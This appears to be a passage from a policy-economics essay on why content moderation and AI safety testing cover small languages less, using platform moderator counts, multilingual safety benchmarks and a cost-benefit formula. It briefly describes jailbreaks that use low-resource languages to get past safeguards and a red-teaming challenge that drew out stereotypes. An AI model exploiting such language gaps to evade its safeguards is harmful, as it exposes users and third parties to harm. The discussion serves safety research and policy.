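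Amharic and Oromo have almost 95 million speakers combined, according to MultiLingual's *Facebook linguistic gaps allow hate speech to spread, don't match demographic realities*, but the Council on Foreign Relations puts the number of Facebook users in Ethiopia at seven million. Two outside fact-checking organisations had a total of five people to scan those users' posts, or 0.7 per million users, not counting Facebook's own staff. This fits the cost explanation, since seven million users in a poor country bring in little advertising money. *Inequalities and Content Moderation*, a scholarly article focused on Africa, likewise links weak moderation to markets that companies see as unprofitable.

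The break-even rule fits the timing of these decisions less well. Haugen said that Facebook added languages "usually under crisis conditions" and that even a minimal system could take up to a year to build. In the rule, a crisis raises b(L), the benefit of covering each user, because the company now risks a scandal, while the number of users and the fixed cost stay the same. MultiLingual reports that Facebook gave Amharic and Oromo priority in the first half of 2021, months after the war began, partly because of the risk of violence. A company that waits for a crisis and then needs a year to build a classifier will miss much of the crisis. This delay does not depend on how fast the audience grows.

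Facebook replied that it had been investing in Ethiopia for two years. It told Vice that it had expanded its review of posts to Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. A spokeswoman quoted by TechCentral said it could now detect hate speech in Amharic and Oromo automatically.

The gaps in Facebook's moderation in India are harder to explain by a small audience, since India had more Facebook users than any other country. In a document that TechCentral's source dates to 2021, employees wrote that because of "our lack of Hindi and Bengali classifiers", much anti-Muslim content was never flagged. Yet Facebook says it introduced hate speech classifiers for Hindi in 2018 and Bengali in 2020. Both accounts could be true if the classifiers existed but missed this kind of post, in which case they did not protect Hindi and Bengali speakers very well.

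People know about the Ethiopian case because there was a war and someone leaked the documents. If Facebook covered a language early and nothing happened, or if moderation failed without making the news, there is no case to study. The documents are good evidence that crises sometimes led Facebook to add languages, but they cannot show how often a crisis was needed.

### Moderators for each EU language

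Figures on large platforms' moderation staff for official European Union (EU) languages are available without leaks. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law, sets extra reporting duties for platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) quotes the article that requires these platforms to report their moderation staff for each official EU language. Since July 2025, the platforms have had to use a common template for their reports.

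A Danish government study, *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, 2026), collected figures from eight platforms for July to December 2025. The table below divides the number of moderators who speak each language by the population of the EU countries where it is the main language. Population is more reliable than the platforms' own user counts, since YouTube reports 47 million users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, 2026). Facebook and Instagram share moderators, so they appear together as Meta.

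| Language | Population (millions) | Meta | TikTok | YouTube | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 93 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Italian | 59 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 0.02 |
| Polish | 37 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Swedish | 10.6 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Danish | 6.0 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Slovak | 5.4 | 11.3 | 4.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Latvian | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Estonian | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 7.9 | 0 |
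| Maltese | 0.57 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If hiring the first few moderators in a language is a fixed cost and hiring the rest is a marginal cost, some small languages should have no moderators. The small languages that a platform does cover should have slightly more moderators per head than large languages, because even a small team needs a minimum number of people. YouTube comes closest to this pattern, with no moderators for Maltese but about three times as many per head for Latvian as for German.

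Meta, by contrast, has one moderator for Maltese, two for Latvian and three for Estonian, so it has crossed the threshold in each language but has very few moderators per head. This may be partly because many people in Latvia and Estonia speak Russian. Russian is not an official EU language, so the table leaves out Russian-speaking moderators. Haj Taleb, in *Making the Digital Service Act Work in Arabic*, criticises the law for leaving out Arabic in the same way. Income doesn't explain Meta's choices either, because Danes are richer than Slovaks but have fewer than half as many moderators per head.

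These ratios can be misleading for Spanish and Portuguese, because most moderators in those languages probably review posts from Latin America. Meta has 2,961 Spanish-speaking and 1,923 Portuguese-speaking moderators, which the Danish study contrasts with the handful for Maltese and the Baltic languages. For Portuguese, there are 180 moderators per million people in Portugal but only about 8 per million native speakers worldwide. The worldwide figure for Spanish is about 6 per million, and both are close to the figure for German.

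X's choices are the least consistent with a break-even rule. It lists one moderator each for Italian, Bulgarian, Greek and Irish, and none for Polish or Dutch. A company that weighed audience against cost would not cover Irish before Polish. X may have asked its existing staff which languages they speak. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, which uses reports from 2023 and 2024, found similar numbers of Italian and Bulgarian moderators on X, although Italian posts were 78 times as common. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had 7% to 9% as many moderators per post as English.

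Across the eight platforms, a language's number of speakers matters most at the extremes. Every platform has moderators for English, German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, and only two have any for Irish or Maltese. The number of speakers matters much less in between, where five platforms have moderators for Latvian and only four for Czech, which has more than five times as many speakers. Unlike Latvian, Irish and Maltese are also at a disadvantage because English is an official language in Ireland and Malta. Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok had no moderators for either language that year but said it covered at least one official language of every member state. That is true if English counts, and publishers use the same reasoning when they rely on bilingual readers.

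Companies with the same number of users make different choices. TikTok and LinkedIn each report 1.5 million users in Denmark, but TikTok has 11 Danish-speaking moderators and LinkedIn has none. LinkedIn, a site for professional contacts, probably has fewer dangerous posts. Snapchat has 56, or 21 per million Danish users, and is the only one of the eight platforms to have increased its number per user since 2023. Children's share of use does not seem to explain the increase, because they account for an estimated 39% of the time people in Denmark spend on Snapchat and 43% on TikTok, which cut its Danish moderators from 27 to 11. Neither company gives a reason in its report.

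The counts are also rough. Some platforms count a moderator once for each language they speak, and few disclose whether their moderators work full time. X lists more English-speaking moderators (1,088) than moderators in total (1,059).

#### What the law changed

The DSA makes platforms publish these numbers but sets no minimum. Between 2023 and 2025 LinkedIn added five languages and Pinterest dropped three, and the changes across all eight platforms add up to a net gain of two. Meanwhile, the number of moderators has fallen sharply. TikTok had 6,354 for the EU in the first half of 2024 and 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). Shopifreaks also reports that Meta's total fell from about 7,700 to 5,900 between its March and August 2026 reports. Disclosure alone did not stop these cuts, though staffing might have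 fallen further without the law.

A law with fines may have had more effect. Germany passed its own law on online hate speech in 2017, with fines of up to €50 million. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation (2026)* estimates that the moderators Twitter reported in 2023 could review about 25% of hateful tweets in German but only 1% in Spanish. Twitter had 81 German-speaking moderators and 20 Spanish-speaking ones, according to the Daily Dot, although far more people speak Spanish. In the break-even rule, a fine raises the cost to the company of leaving German uncovered. Germany is also a rich advertising market, so the law may not be the only reason for the difference.

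Meta has said it is moving moderation work to AI systems, and TikTok's automated systems already made 94.1% of its removals in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today. Automation makes protecting a language more of a fixed cost. Once a company has a good Latvian classifier, it can run it on any number of posts for very little, but it must first be willing to build and check one for fewer than two million people.

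### What AI companies have proposed and promised

AI developers have no legal duty comparable to the DSA's language reports, but their trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, published criteria for choosing languages in July 2026. The forum was founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) covers the most dangerous uses of AI, namely serious cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It acknowledges that safety training, which is done by the companies the forum represents, "rarely occurs in non-English languages".

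Because no developer can test thousands of languages in full, the Forum suggests three tiers. The first tier would get full evaluation capability, and developers would choose its languages by number of speakers, the presence of dangerous groups, variety of language families and scripts, and the resources available. The second tier would cover more languages with a basic capability. The third would give low-resource languages a minimum level of safety and some targeted research. Jailbreak tests would cover more languages than other tests, since an attacker can use a language that few customers speak.

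The criteria do not include paying customers. If companies followed them, coverage would depend more on speakers and threats than on revenue, contrary to the first prediction of the cost explanation. But the criteria also conflict with each other. A shortage of resources is a reason to put Hausa in the lowest tier, yet the Forum also lists low-resource status as a risk factor that developers should consider, because attackers may exploit weaker safeguards. The Forum does not say which consideration should take priority. It assigns no languages to the tiers and sets no deadlines, so a company could present any current selection of languages as consistent with the criteria.

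These tests would also cost much more per language than the general safety test priced earlier. Each one needs people who are both fluent in the language and expert in a field such as biology. Export controls can restrict who sees the questions, and every additional translator or translation service could leak them. The Forum suggests that government AI institutes bring together the experts and provide secure facilities, which would move part of the fixed cost to the public.

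Developers had made a broader promise at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments included one on "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". The participants included the Indian companies Sarvam and Gnani.ai as well as global AI firms (IANS, *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*). In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcome this commitment as the first clear requirement for developers to evaluate their models in many languages, though it is not binding.

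In a description quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, the Indian ministry refers to the "effectiveness" of AI systems across languages and cultures. A company could satisfy that description with knowledge tests, which are cheaper than safety tests and already common in many languages. BharatBench, for example, employed linguists in 22 Indian languages to test what models can do, but Mustafa and Wu found no safety benchmark for Indian languages on that scale.

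The Forum's paper is one sign that companies are following through on the commitments. It cites them less than five months after the summit, but it proposes tests without reporting results. Anthropic's standard safety tests still covered the same seven languages in September, though the company may have tested others without publishing the results. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, has promised to track what companies do about commitments from this and earlier summits.

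### Languages that governments and charities pay for

Singapore has about six million people and four official languages, so it is a small market for any one of them, but its government has paid for several kinds of multilingual testing. It led the joint government test described earlier with Japan and the United Kingdom. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the other partners as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea. The list of partners largely explains the choice of the ten languages. Swahili, Korean, Japanese, French and Malay were each represented by a participating government, though Bengali was not. Public funding removes the need for paying users, but an institution must still be willing to do the work for each language.

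Singapore's media regulator also ran a red-teaming challenge with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence in November 2024. People from nine countries in Asia and the Pacific tried to get four models, including Claude and Llama, to produce cultural stereotypes in their own languages and in English. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they succeeded more than 1,000 times in regional languages. The Forum reports over 350 participants, while *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025), from the responsible ministry, MDDI, reports just over 50; the larger figure may include people who took part online. The government planned to turn the results into benchmarks, so that later tests would need fewer people.

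This spending seems to have produced tests that the market did not. Only three of the 27 safety benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review received full marks for dialects and mixed languages, and two of those three are for Singapore. They attribute this to government investment and the recognised status of Singlish. They found nothing comparable for South Asia or West Africa, where people mix languages just as much.

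In Africa, charitable funding has paid for some of the work. The Lacuna Fund, which supports datasets for machine learning, provided the outside funding for the more than 20 institutions behind AfriHate. AfriHate is the kind of data a company needs to build a hate speech classifier, and it appeared about five years after Facebook's audit found no such classifier for Amharic. It has roughly 75,000 items, or about 5,000 per language, but in some languages fewer than 200 are examples of hate speech, which is very few to train a classifier on.

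Mustafa and Wu also connect AraSafe, the Arabic benchmark, with dedicated institutional investment. One likely reason it needed such support is that developers can use a public benchmark for free, so it earns its maker nothing, however many people it helps. A small audience can't be the reason, because Arabic has a huge number of speakers, some in very rich countries.

Like a translation grant, this money pays a fixed cost that the audience would not cover. But a translation grant usually goes to a publisher that has already agreed to publish the book, whereas researchers can finish a safety dataset without any developer having agreed to use it. Mustafa and Wu looked for signs of practical use among the 27 safety benchmarks and found only one, S-Eval, that an industrial partner had put into use. They scored AraSafe 0 out of 2 for readiness for practical use and AfriHate 1 out of 2. Developers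 may use such datasets privately, but they are not required to.

A model that lacks local knowledge can put the people who use it at risk. Lemofouet and colleagues summarise a 2025 paper by Inuwa-Dutse in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, recommended toxic local products as safe for people when answering in Hausa. The language has tens of millions of speakers in Nigeria and neighbouring countries. The summary gives examples but no rate or reports of injury, and researchers tend to publish the worst answers they find. It therefore does not show how common such advice is or whether the model would have done better in English.

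The case still matters because an innocent user who wants safe advice may be poisoned. In a jailbreak, the user wants the dangerous answer and the harm mostly falls on others. Refusal training would not necessarily help, since the question is harmless and deserves an answer. Translating an English test would not necessarily reveal the problem either, because its prompts would not mention products sold in northern Nigeria. Someone would have to pay a person who knows those products to write the questions, and the people most at risk are unlikely to be OpenAI's highest-paying customers.

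## Where the comparison with publishing fails

The break-even rule treats a safeguard like an edition of a book and so doesn't account for a difference between them. A Yoruba speaker can't read a Danish novel in Yoruba if nobody has translated it, but can ask a language model a question in Yoruba and get an answer even if nobody has ever tested the model's safeguards in that language.

### The product is already there

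When a language has too few readers to cover the cost of translating a book, the book isn't translated, and speakers of that language are no worse off than before. A language model, however, can already answer in a language before anyone decides whether to pay for safeguards in it, and that ability may improve for years in the meantime.

Anthropic publishes its models' scores on a knowledge test in 14 languages, each as a percentage of the same model's score in English. The table compares figures from October 2025 with those in Anthropic's *Multilingual support* in November 2026. In both years, every model scored lowest in Yoruba and second lowest in Swahili.

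| Model | Year of table | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2025 | 64.7% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2026 | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 89.5% | 78.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 99.2% | 98.5% |

Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would get 25% right. If Haiku 3.5 got 80% right in English, it got about 37% right in Yoruba, which is not much better than guessing. A year later, the best model in the table was almost as good in Yoruba as in English.

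The two tables are only roughly comparable. In 2026, Anthropic used a different translation of the questions, let the models reason for as long as they needed, and left out up to 1.7% of the questions, which a safety filter had blocked or the model had not answered. Percentages of the English score also bunch together as models approach full marks. Still, the gain in Yoruba is probably too large for these changes to explain fully.

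Language models also gain new languages in large groups. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many people had at least one ready-to-use conversational model in their language from 2020 to 2024. Mobile phones and personal computers spread slowly at first, but this number rose steeply from the start because companies train a model in hundreds of languages at once. The break-even rule implies that smaller languages cross the threshold years after larger ones. If safety work follows that order, speakers of each language already have a working chatbot while they wait for the safety work.

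Anthropic says that Claude can read and write most of the world's languages, and advises customers to test the ones they need. A hospital and a bank in Lagos would each have to pay for its own Yoruba test, although the developer could pay for one and share the results.

The formula can be adjusted for this. In publishing, the benefit of an edition is measured against having no book. The benefit b(L) of a safeguard has to be measured against what the model does without it, which depends on how often the model answers a harmful request instead of refusing and how often the answer is good enough to act on. Suppose a model answers 20% of harmful requests in some language and half of those answers are usable, so that 10% of harmful requests get a usable answer. If the model's command of the language improves until 95% of those answers are usable, the rate rises to 19%, and covering the language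 becomes almost twice as valuable without any change in the number of users.

That calculation assumes that the model doesn't refuse more often as it learns the language. This may be wrong, because a model that reads Yoruba better may also recognise harmful requests in Yoruba better. Among the models tested in African languages, some newer ones were safer and others were more dangerous, so the adjusted formula needs measurements for each model.

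A developer could also recreate the situation in publishing by blocking every language it has not tested. Amazon does something similar when it withholds machine translations that fail its quality checks. But blocking Yoruba would now deprive Yoruba speakers of a service that works nearly as well for them as for English speakers.

### Harm to people who are not customers

A bad translation usually harms the person who bought it, but when a model helps someone write threats or run a scam in Hausa, the victim may never have used the model. Economists call this an *externality*, a harm or benefit to someone outside the transaction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of fake intimate images, which harm the victims but not the developer. It adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, comes late or is hard to trace.

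*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) made much the same argument before chatbots were common. One of its examples is software that courts buy to predict the risk an accused person poses before trial. A biased prediction hurts the accused, but the court is the customer. The paper concludes that AI companies can be expected to spend too little on preventing such harms.

Publishers also ignore some of a book's value, since they can't charge every reader what it is worth to them. But a reader who badly wants a book can offer to pay more. Scam victims can't pay for refusal training in advance, because nobody knows who they will be.

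Suppose 100,000 people use a model in some language, covering that language costs $50,000, and coverage is worth $0.20 per user to the developer. The developer's benefit is $20,000, so it leaves the language out. If coverage would also prevent harm to outsiders worth $0.50 per user, the total benefit is $70,000, and society loses $20,000 without it. The developer would cover the language if it had to pay for at least 60% of the harm to outsiders, because its own benefit would then reach $50,000.

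Liability law is one way to make an AI company pay for the harm its product causes. Member states of the European Union have until 9 December 2026 to apply a new directive on defective products. According to LexBlog's *EU member states begin rolling out new product liability rules* (2025), the directive makes manufacturers liable whether or not they were at fault, and it covers AI, other software and psychological harm. The article quoted in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* gives anyone harmed by a defective product a right to compensation, so the victim need not be a customer.

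It will probably be hard to apply this to a missing safeguard. A court would have to decide that a model was defective because it refused a request in English but not in Maltese, and that the developer was responsible for what a third party did with the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices, and that developers, the companies that build on their models, and users share responsibility. The EU proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed a member of the European Parliament who wants new rules to fill the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are divided over bringing such rules back.

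European law would also help Maltese speakers more than Yoruba speakers. A victim in Nigeria would usually need a Nigerian court or regulator able to act against a foreign company. Liability could therefore raise b(L) most for the languages of rich countries with strong courts, as Germany's fines for online hate speech seem to have done for German.

Regulators could instead require developers to test their models in particular languages. This would remove the need to trace each harm, but someone would have to choose the languages, and a developer could comply by running a cheap test.

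### A weakness that people elsewhere can use

A Faroese translation of a novel is valuable only to people who read Faroese, but a safeguard in Faroese may also protect people who do not know the language, because anyone can send a request in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people can sometimes get around safeguards by using a language that is uncommon in the training data. Part of the value of covering a language therefore does not depend on how many people speak it.

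The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a similar problem. A *public good* is something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped to pay for it, such as flood protection. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it sometimes equals the smallest contribution, like the strength of a chain. Hirshleifer (1985) wrote this as

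X = min xᵢ

where xᵢ is the contribution of person i and X is the amount that everyone gets. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, gives the example of a city wall that protects the city only as well as its lowest point does.

For a person willing to try any language, a model's safeguards are like that wall. The break-even rule then needs another term:

b(L) × N(L) + W(L) > F(L)

N(L) is still the number of people who use the model in language L, and F(L) is the fixed cost of covering L. W(L) is the value of closing a weakness that people elsewhere could exploit, and it does not depend on N(L).

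In the example above, b × N was $20,000 and F was $50,000. If covering the language also lowers the chance of a $40 million loss somewhere in the world by one in a thousand, W is $40,000. The left side of the rule rises to $60,000, and the language is worth covering. It would still be worth covering with 50,000 users, since b × N would be $10,000 and the total would equal the cost.

#### Whether unreliable answers make W small

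One objection is that a model with weak safeguards in a language is often bad at the language too, so its answers would be of little use. If only half of the answers are usable, W falls to $20,000 and the total to $40,000, which is too little to justify coverage. In this example, coverage is justified only if at least 75% of the answers are usable.

This objection was strong for Haiku 3.5 in Yoruba but is weak for the best models of late 2026. A high score on multiple-choice questions doesn't prove that a model can write a long, accurate answer, but evidence from written answers also suggests that the objection is weak for several commercial models. When Zhang and colleagues checked whether apparently safe replies were failures to understand, GPT-4.1 mini had misunderstood only 0.32% of prompts in Javanese and none in the nine other languages. Many smaller open models still write nonsense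 in such languages, and W is small for them.

W is also small if there is no weakness to close. The best models have narrow safety gaps in the available tests, so W should be largest for a model that knows a language well but has poor safeguards in it. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a high rate of harmful answers in Yoruba, may have been an example.

#### Which link is weakest

Hirshleifer's formula also gives a reason to doubt that covering one more language achieves much. If safeguards stop 95% of harmful requests in English and 60% in both Yoruba and Igbo, improving the Yoruba safeguards alone leaves the minimum at 60%. A developer gets the full benefit only by improving the safeguards in every weak language. This is an argument for giving all languages basic protection before giving a few of them strong protection.

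English may also be the weakest language, as Zhang and colleagues found for about a third of their model configurations. On a second set of prompts, it was the weakest in 22 of 53 configurations. In those models, safeguards for a small language would not raise the minimum, so W would be zero, though the safeguards would still help the people who speak that language.

The strict minimum exaggerates both problems, because few people will try every language. Fixing one of several weaknesses still makes the next one harder to find.

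A person can also choose among similar models from several companies. If a careless competitor's model gives the same help in English, closing a gap in Yoruba prevents little harm. Varian reaches a similar result for two parties who share a weakest-link system. The party with the least to gain relative to its costs determines how reliable the system is, and the other has no reason to do more. Hirshleifer is more optimistic. He finds that people contribute closer to the ideal amount under the weakest-link rule than when the result depends on their total contributions, because anyone who does less lowers the result for everyone, including themselves. That depends on contributors caring about the result, and a company that bears little of the harm may not.

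Varian also finds that holding parties liable regardless of fault does not generally work in weakest-link cases, because a party that expects full compensation has no reason to take care. A better rule sets a standard of care and penalises whoever falls below it. For AI companies, the standard might be a minimum safety level in an agreed list of languages. Varian's objection to liability without fault is weaker when the victim is a member of the public, who can do nothing to improve a model's safeguards.

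In publishing, an English translation can lead to translations into other languages, so it has some value beyond its own readers. This extra value favours the largest language, while W can favour the smallest ones.

### Safeguards that languages share

A publisher who pays for a Czech translation must still pay in full for a Slovak one, though the two languages are very close. Ginsburgh and colleagues considered whether publishers might translate less between such languages because people could read the originals. They found no evidence of this, and publishers do translate between Czech and Slovak.

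Refusal training can carry over to other languages. *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) trained an open model, Sailor2, on 2,014 harmful prompts in formal Indonesian, each paired with a safe answer. It then tested the model on 500 other prompts in formal Indonesian and on versions of those 500 in three other language varieties.

| Language variety | Unsafe answers before | After | Share removed |
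|---|---|---|---|
| Formal Indonesian | 201 | 35 | 83% |
| Colloquial Indonesian | 164 | 29 | 82% |
| Javanese | 196 | 45 | 77% |
| Sundanese | 178 | 45 | 75% |

The model improved about nine tenths as much in Javanese and Sundanese, for which the team had no training data, as it did in formal Indonesian. Its scores on six Indonesian knowledge and reasoning tests fell by less than one percentage point.

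These results probably overstate what a developer would get in practice. The training and test prompts came from the same collection, and GPT-4o both wrote the safe answers and judged the results. The model may also have begun to refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, which Azmi and colleagues did not test. Sailor2 could already handle Javanese and Sundanese, and all the languages in the test are spoken in one country. English safety training carried over much less well to Amharic and Twi in small open models.

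To include sharing in the formula, let t(L) be the share of the harm in language L that training in another language has already removed. Separate training in L then pays only if

(1 − t(L)) × b(L) × N(L) > F(L)

For Javanese, t is 0.77. Even if Javanese data removed all the remaining unsafe answers, the language would need more than four times as many users to justify the same cost as it would without sharing. Sharing therefore makes speakers of small languages safer but weakens the case for spending money on their languages directly. The safeguards could work fairly well even if the count of covered languages were low. Developers can only find out by testing, and tests carry over between languages less than training does, because somebody has to check the answers in each one.

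Shared training can also have shared side effects. Besides extra refusals, Yoon and colleagues found a less visible loss of usefulness in answers to harmless requests. On two of their three sets of harmless requests, the difference in refusals between English and other languages was close to zero in most cases, but a difference in usefulness often remained. When a model answered both with and without its refusal training, the judge's preference depended mostly on which answer was more practical and complete. A safeguard can therefore reduce the value of a product that people already use, whereas a new edition of a book does not make other books worse, so b(L) must be the benefit minus this loss.

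### Harms that the English original leaves out

A literary translator tries to give readers the book its author wrote, but a safety test translated just as faithfully covers only the dangers its English-speaking writers thought of.

IndoSafety was designed to avoid this. Azmi and colleagues took five broad areas of risk from an English dataset and added a sixth for Indonesia, with these seven types of harm:

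- misrepresenting ethnic groups and their traditions
- taking sides in unresolved historical controversies
- giving false or private information about Indonesian people and organisations
- misusing *Pancasila*, the founding philosophy of the Indonesian state, to justify discrimination or violence
- supporting regional separatism
- insulting religions and beliefs or disrupting their rituals
- presenting supernatural claims as scientific fact

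The team wrote 321 local prompts by hand, used a language model to produce more, and checked them all. They had to use a less capable model because the safety filters of GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 blocked the work. They ended up with 1,042 local prompts, or 41% of the main collection of 2,514.

The local prompts have only a small effect on the overall result. Before its safety training, Sailor2 gave unsafe answers to 46% of the local prompts in formal Indonesian and 38% of the others. Its overall rate was 40%, so a test with only general prompts would have come within about two percentage points of it. But that test could not have revealed that the model was misinforming people about local religious practices, so a developer relying on it would not have known to fix the problem.

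The Chinese benchmark FLAMES had a more dramatic result. Mustafa and Wu report that ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 53% of the time to its prompts, which draw on Chinese values such as harmony and benevolence. The rates on two other Chinese tests were 1.6% and 3.1%. The FLAMES prompts were also designed to be harder to recognise as harmful, so their local content explains only part of the difference.

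Local definitions can also be disputed. Azmi and colleagues expect a model to refuse to advocate separatism, which is the convention in Indonesia. People in a region with an independence movement might consider that refusal political censorship, and in many countries it would count as over-refusal. A test written in Indonesia is better informed about the country than a translated one, but Indonesians don't all agree about what a model should refuse.

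The formula needs only a small change here, which is to include in F(L) the cost of finding out what is dangerous in a place and writing new prompts about it. The closest equivalent in publishing is paying a local author for an original book. Cheap machine translation does little to reduce this cost, so it may give many languages a test for harms found in English-speaking countries but few of them a test for local harms.

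### Other explanations for the same gap

Even a corrected cost model may be the wrong explanation for why small languages have fewer safety tests. Developers might neglect a language because it has too little text, because they have always worked in English, or because nobody rewards them for working in other languages. Each of these would have the same effect as fixed costs, but the table shows how the explanations' predictions differ when circumstances change.

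| Explanation | A free, ready-made test appears | Much more text appears online | A fine or scandal makes failures expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | coverage rises | coverage rises if the text makes the work cheaper | coverage rises, mostly where there are many users |
| Data scarcity | little change | coverage rises | little change |
| Habit | little change | little change | coverage rises and stays high afterwards |
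| Weak incentives | little change | little change | coverage rises but falls when the pressure ends |

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) notes that research neglects even languages with plenty of resources, and cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were only in English. A lack of text can't be the main obstacle for well-resourced languages. It better explains the neglect of very small languages, and poor performance once a language has been covered. To separate data scarcity from fixed costs, researchers could compare the coverage of languages with similar amounts of text but very different numbers of users. Only the fixed-cost explanation predicts a difference.

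Developers may keep using English out of habit, because their tools, colleagues and earlier results are in English. Occhini and colleagues counted the models for each language on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while the languages at the bottom gained about four each. The number of speakers explained about 30% of the variation in model counts among languages with at least one model, and a language with ten times as many speakers had only about twice as many models. Nigerian Pidgin has around 85 million speakers and 10 models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, which has about 31 million speakers.

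These models are of every kind, so they show where developers put their effort in general, not in safety. They also aren't clear evidence for habit over fixed costs, because once someone has paid for tools in a language, the next project is cheaper, which would also help the leading languages pull further ahead. Occhini and colleagues attribute the large number of models for Finnish and the Saami languages to the EU's support for minority languages, which fits the prediction that subsidies bring in small languages. Personal taste seems to explain some choices better than cost does. Microsoft offered machine translation for Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, in 2013, when no such system existed for Somali or Igbo.

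People may not write even a cheap test if they gain nothing from it. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) found that papers covering more languages did not receive more citations, so researchers who do the extra work can expect little academic reward. It also found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of papers about it better than the number of speakers did. This fits the idea that paying customers matter most, but another possible reason is that rich countries fund more research. The study covers major international conferences and misses much local work, such as the 396 papers at a single Japanese conference in 2020.

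Weak incentives are the hardest of the three to separate from fixed costs, because they are a low b(L) in the same formula. Doubling b(L) has exactly the same effect on the decision as halving F(L). The actual size of the cost separates them, since a few thousand dollars can stop a large developer only if it sees almost no benefit in the test.

An experiment could better show whether cost causes the lag. A funder could take a group of similar languages without safety tests, choose half at random, and pay for complete tests in those, including native speakers to score each new model's answers. If developers began to use the tests and fix the problems they found, cost would have been the obstacle. If they ignored the free tests, the cause would have to be habit or a lack of reward.
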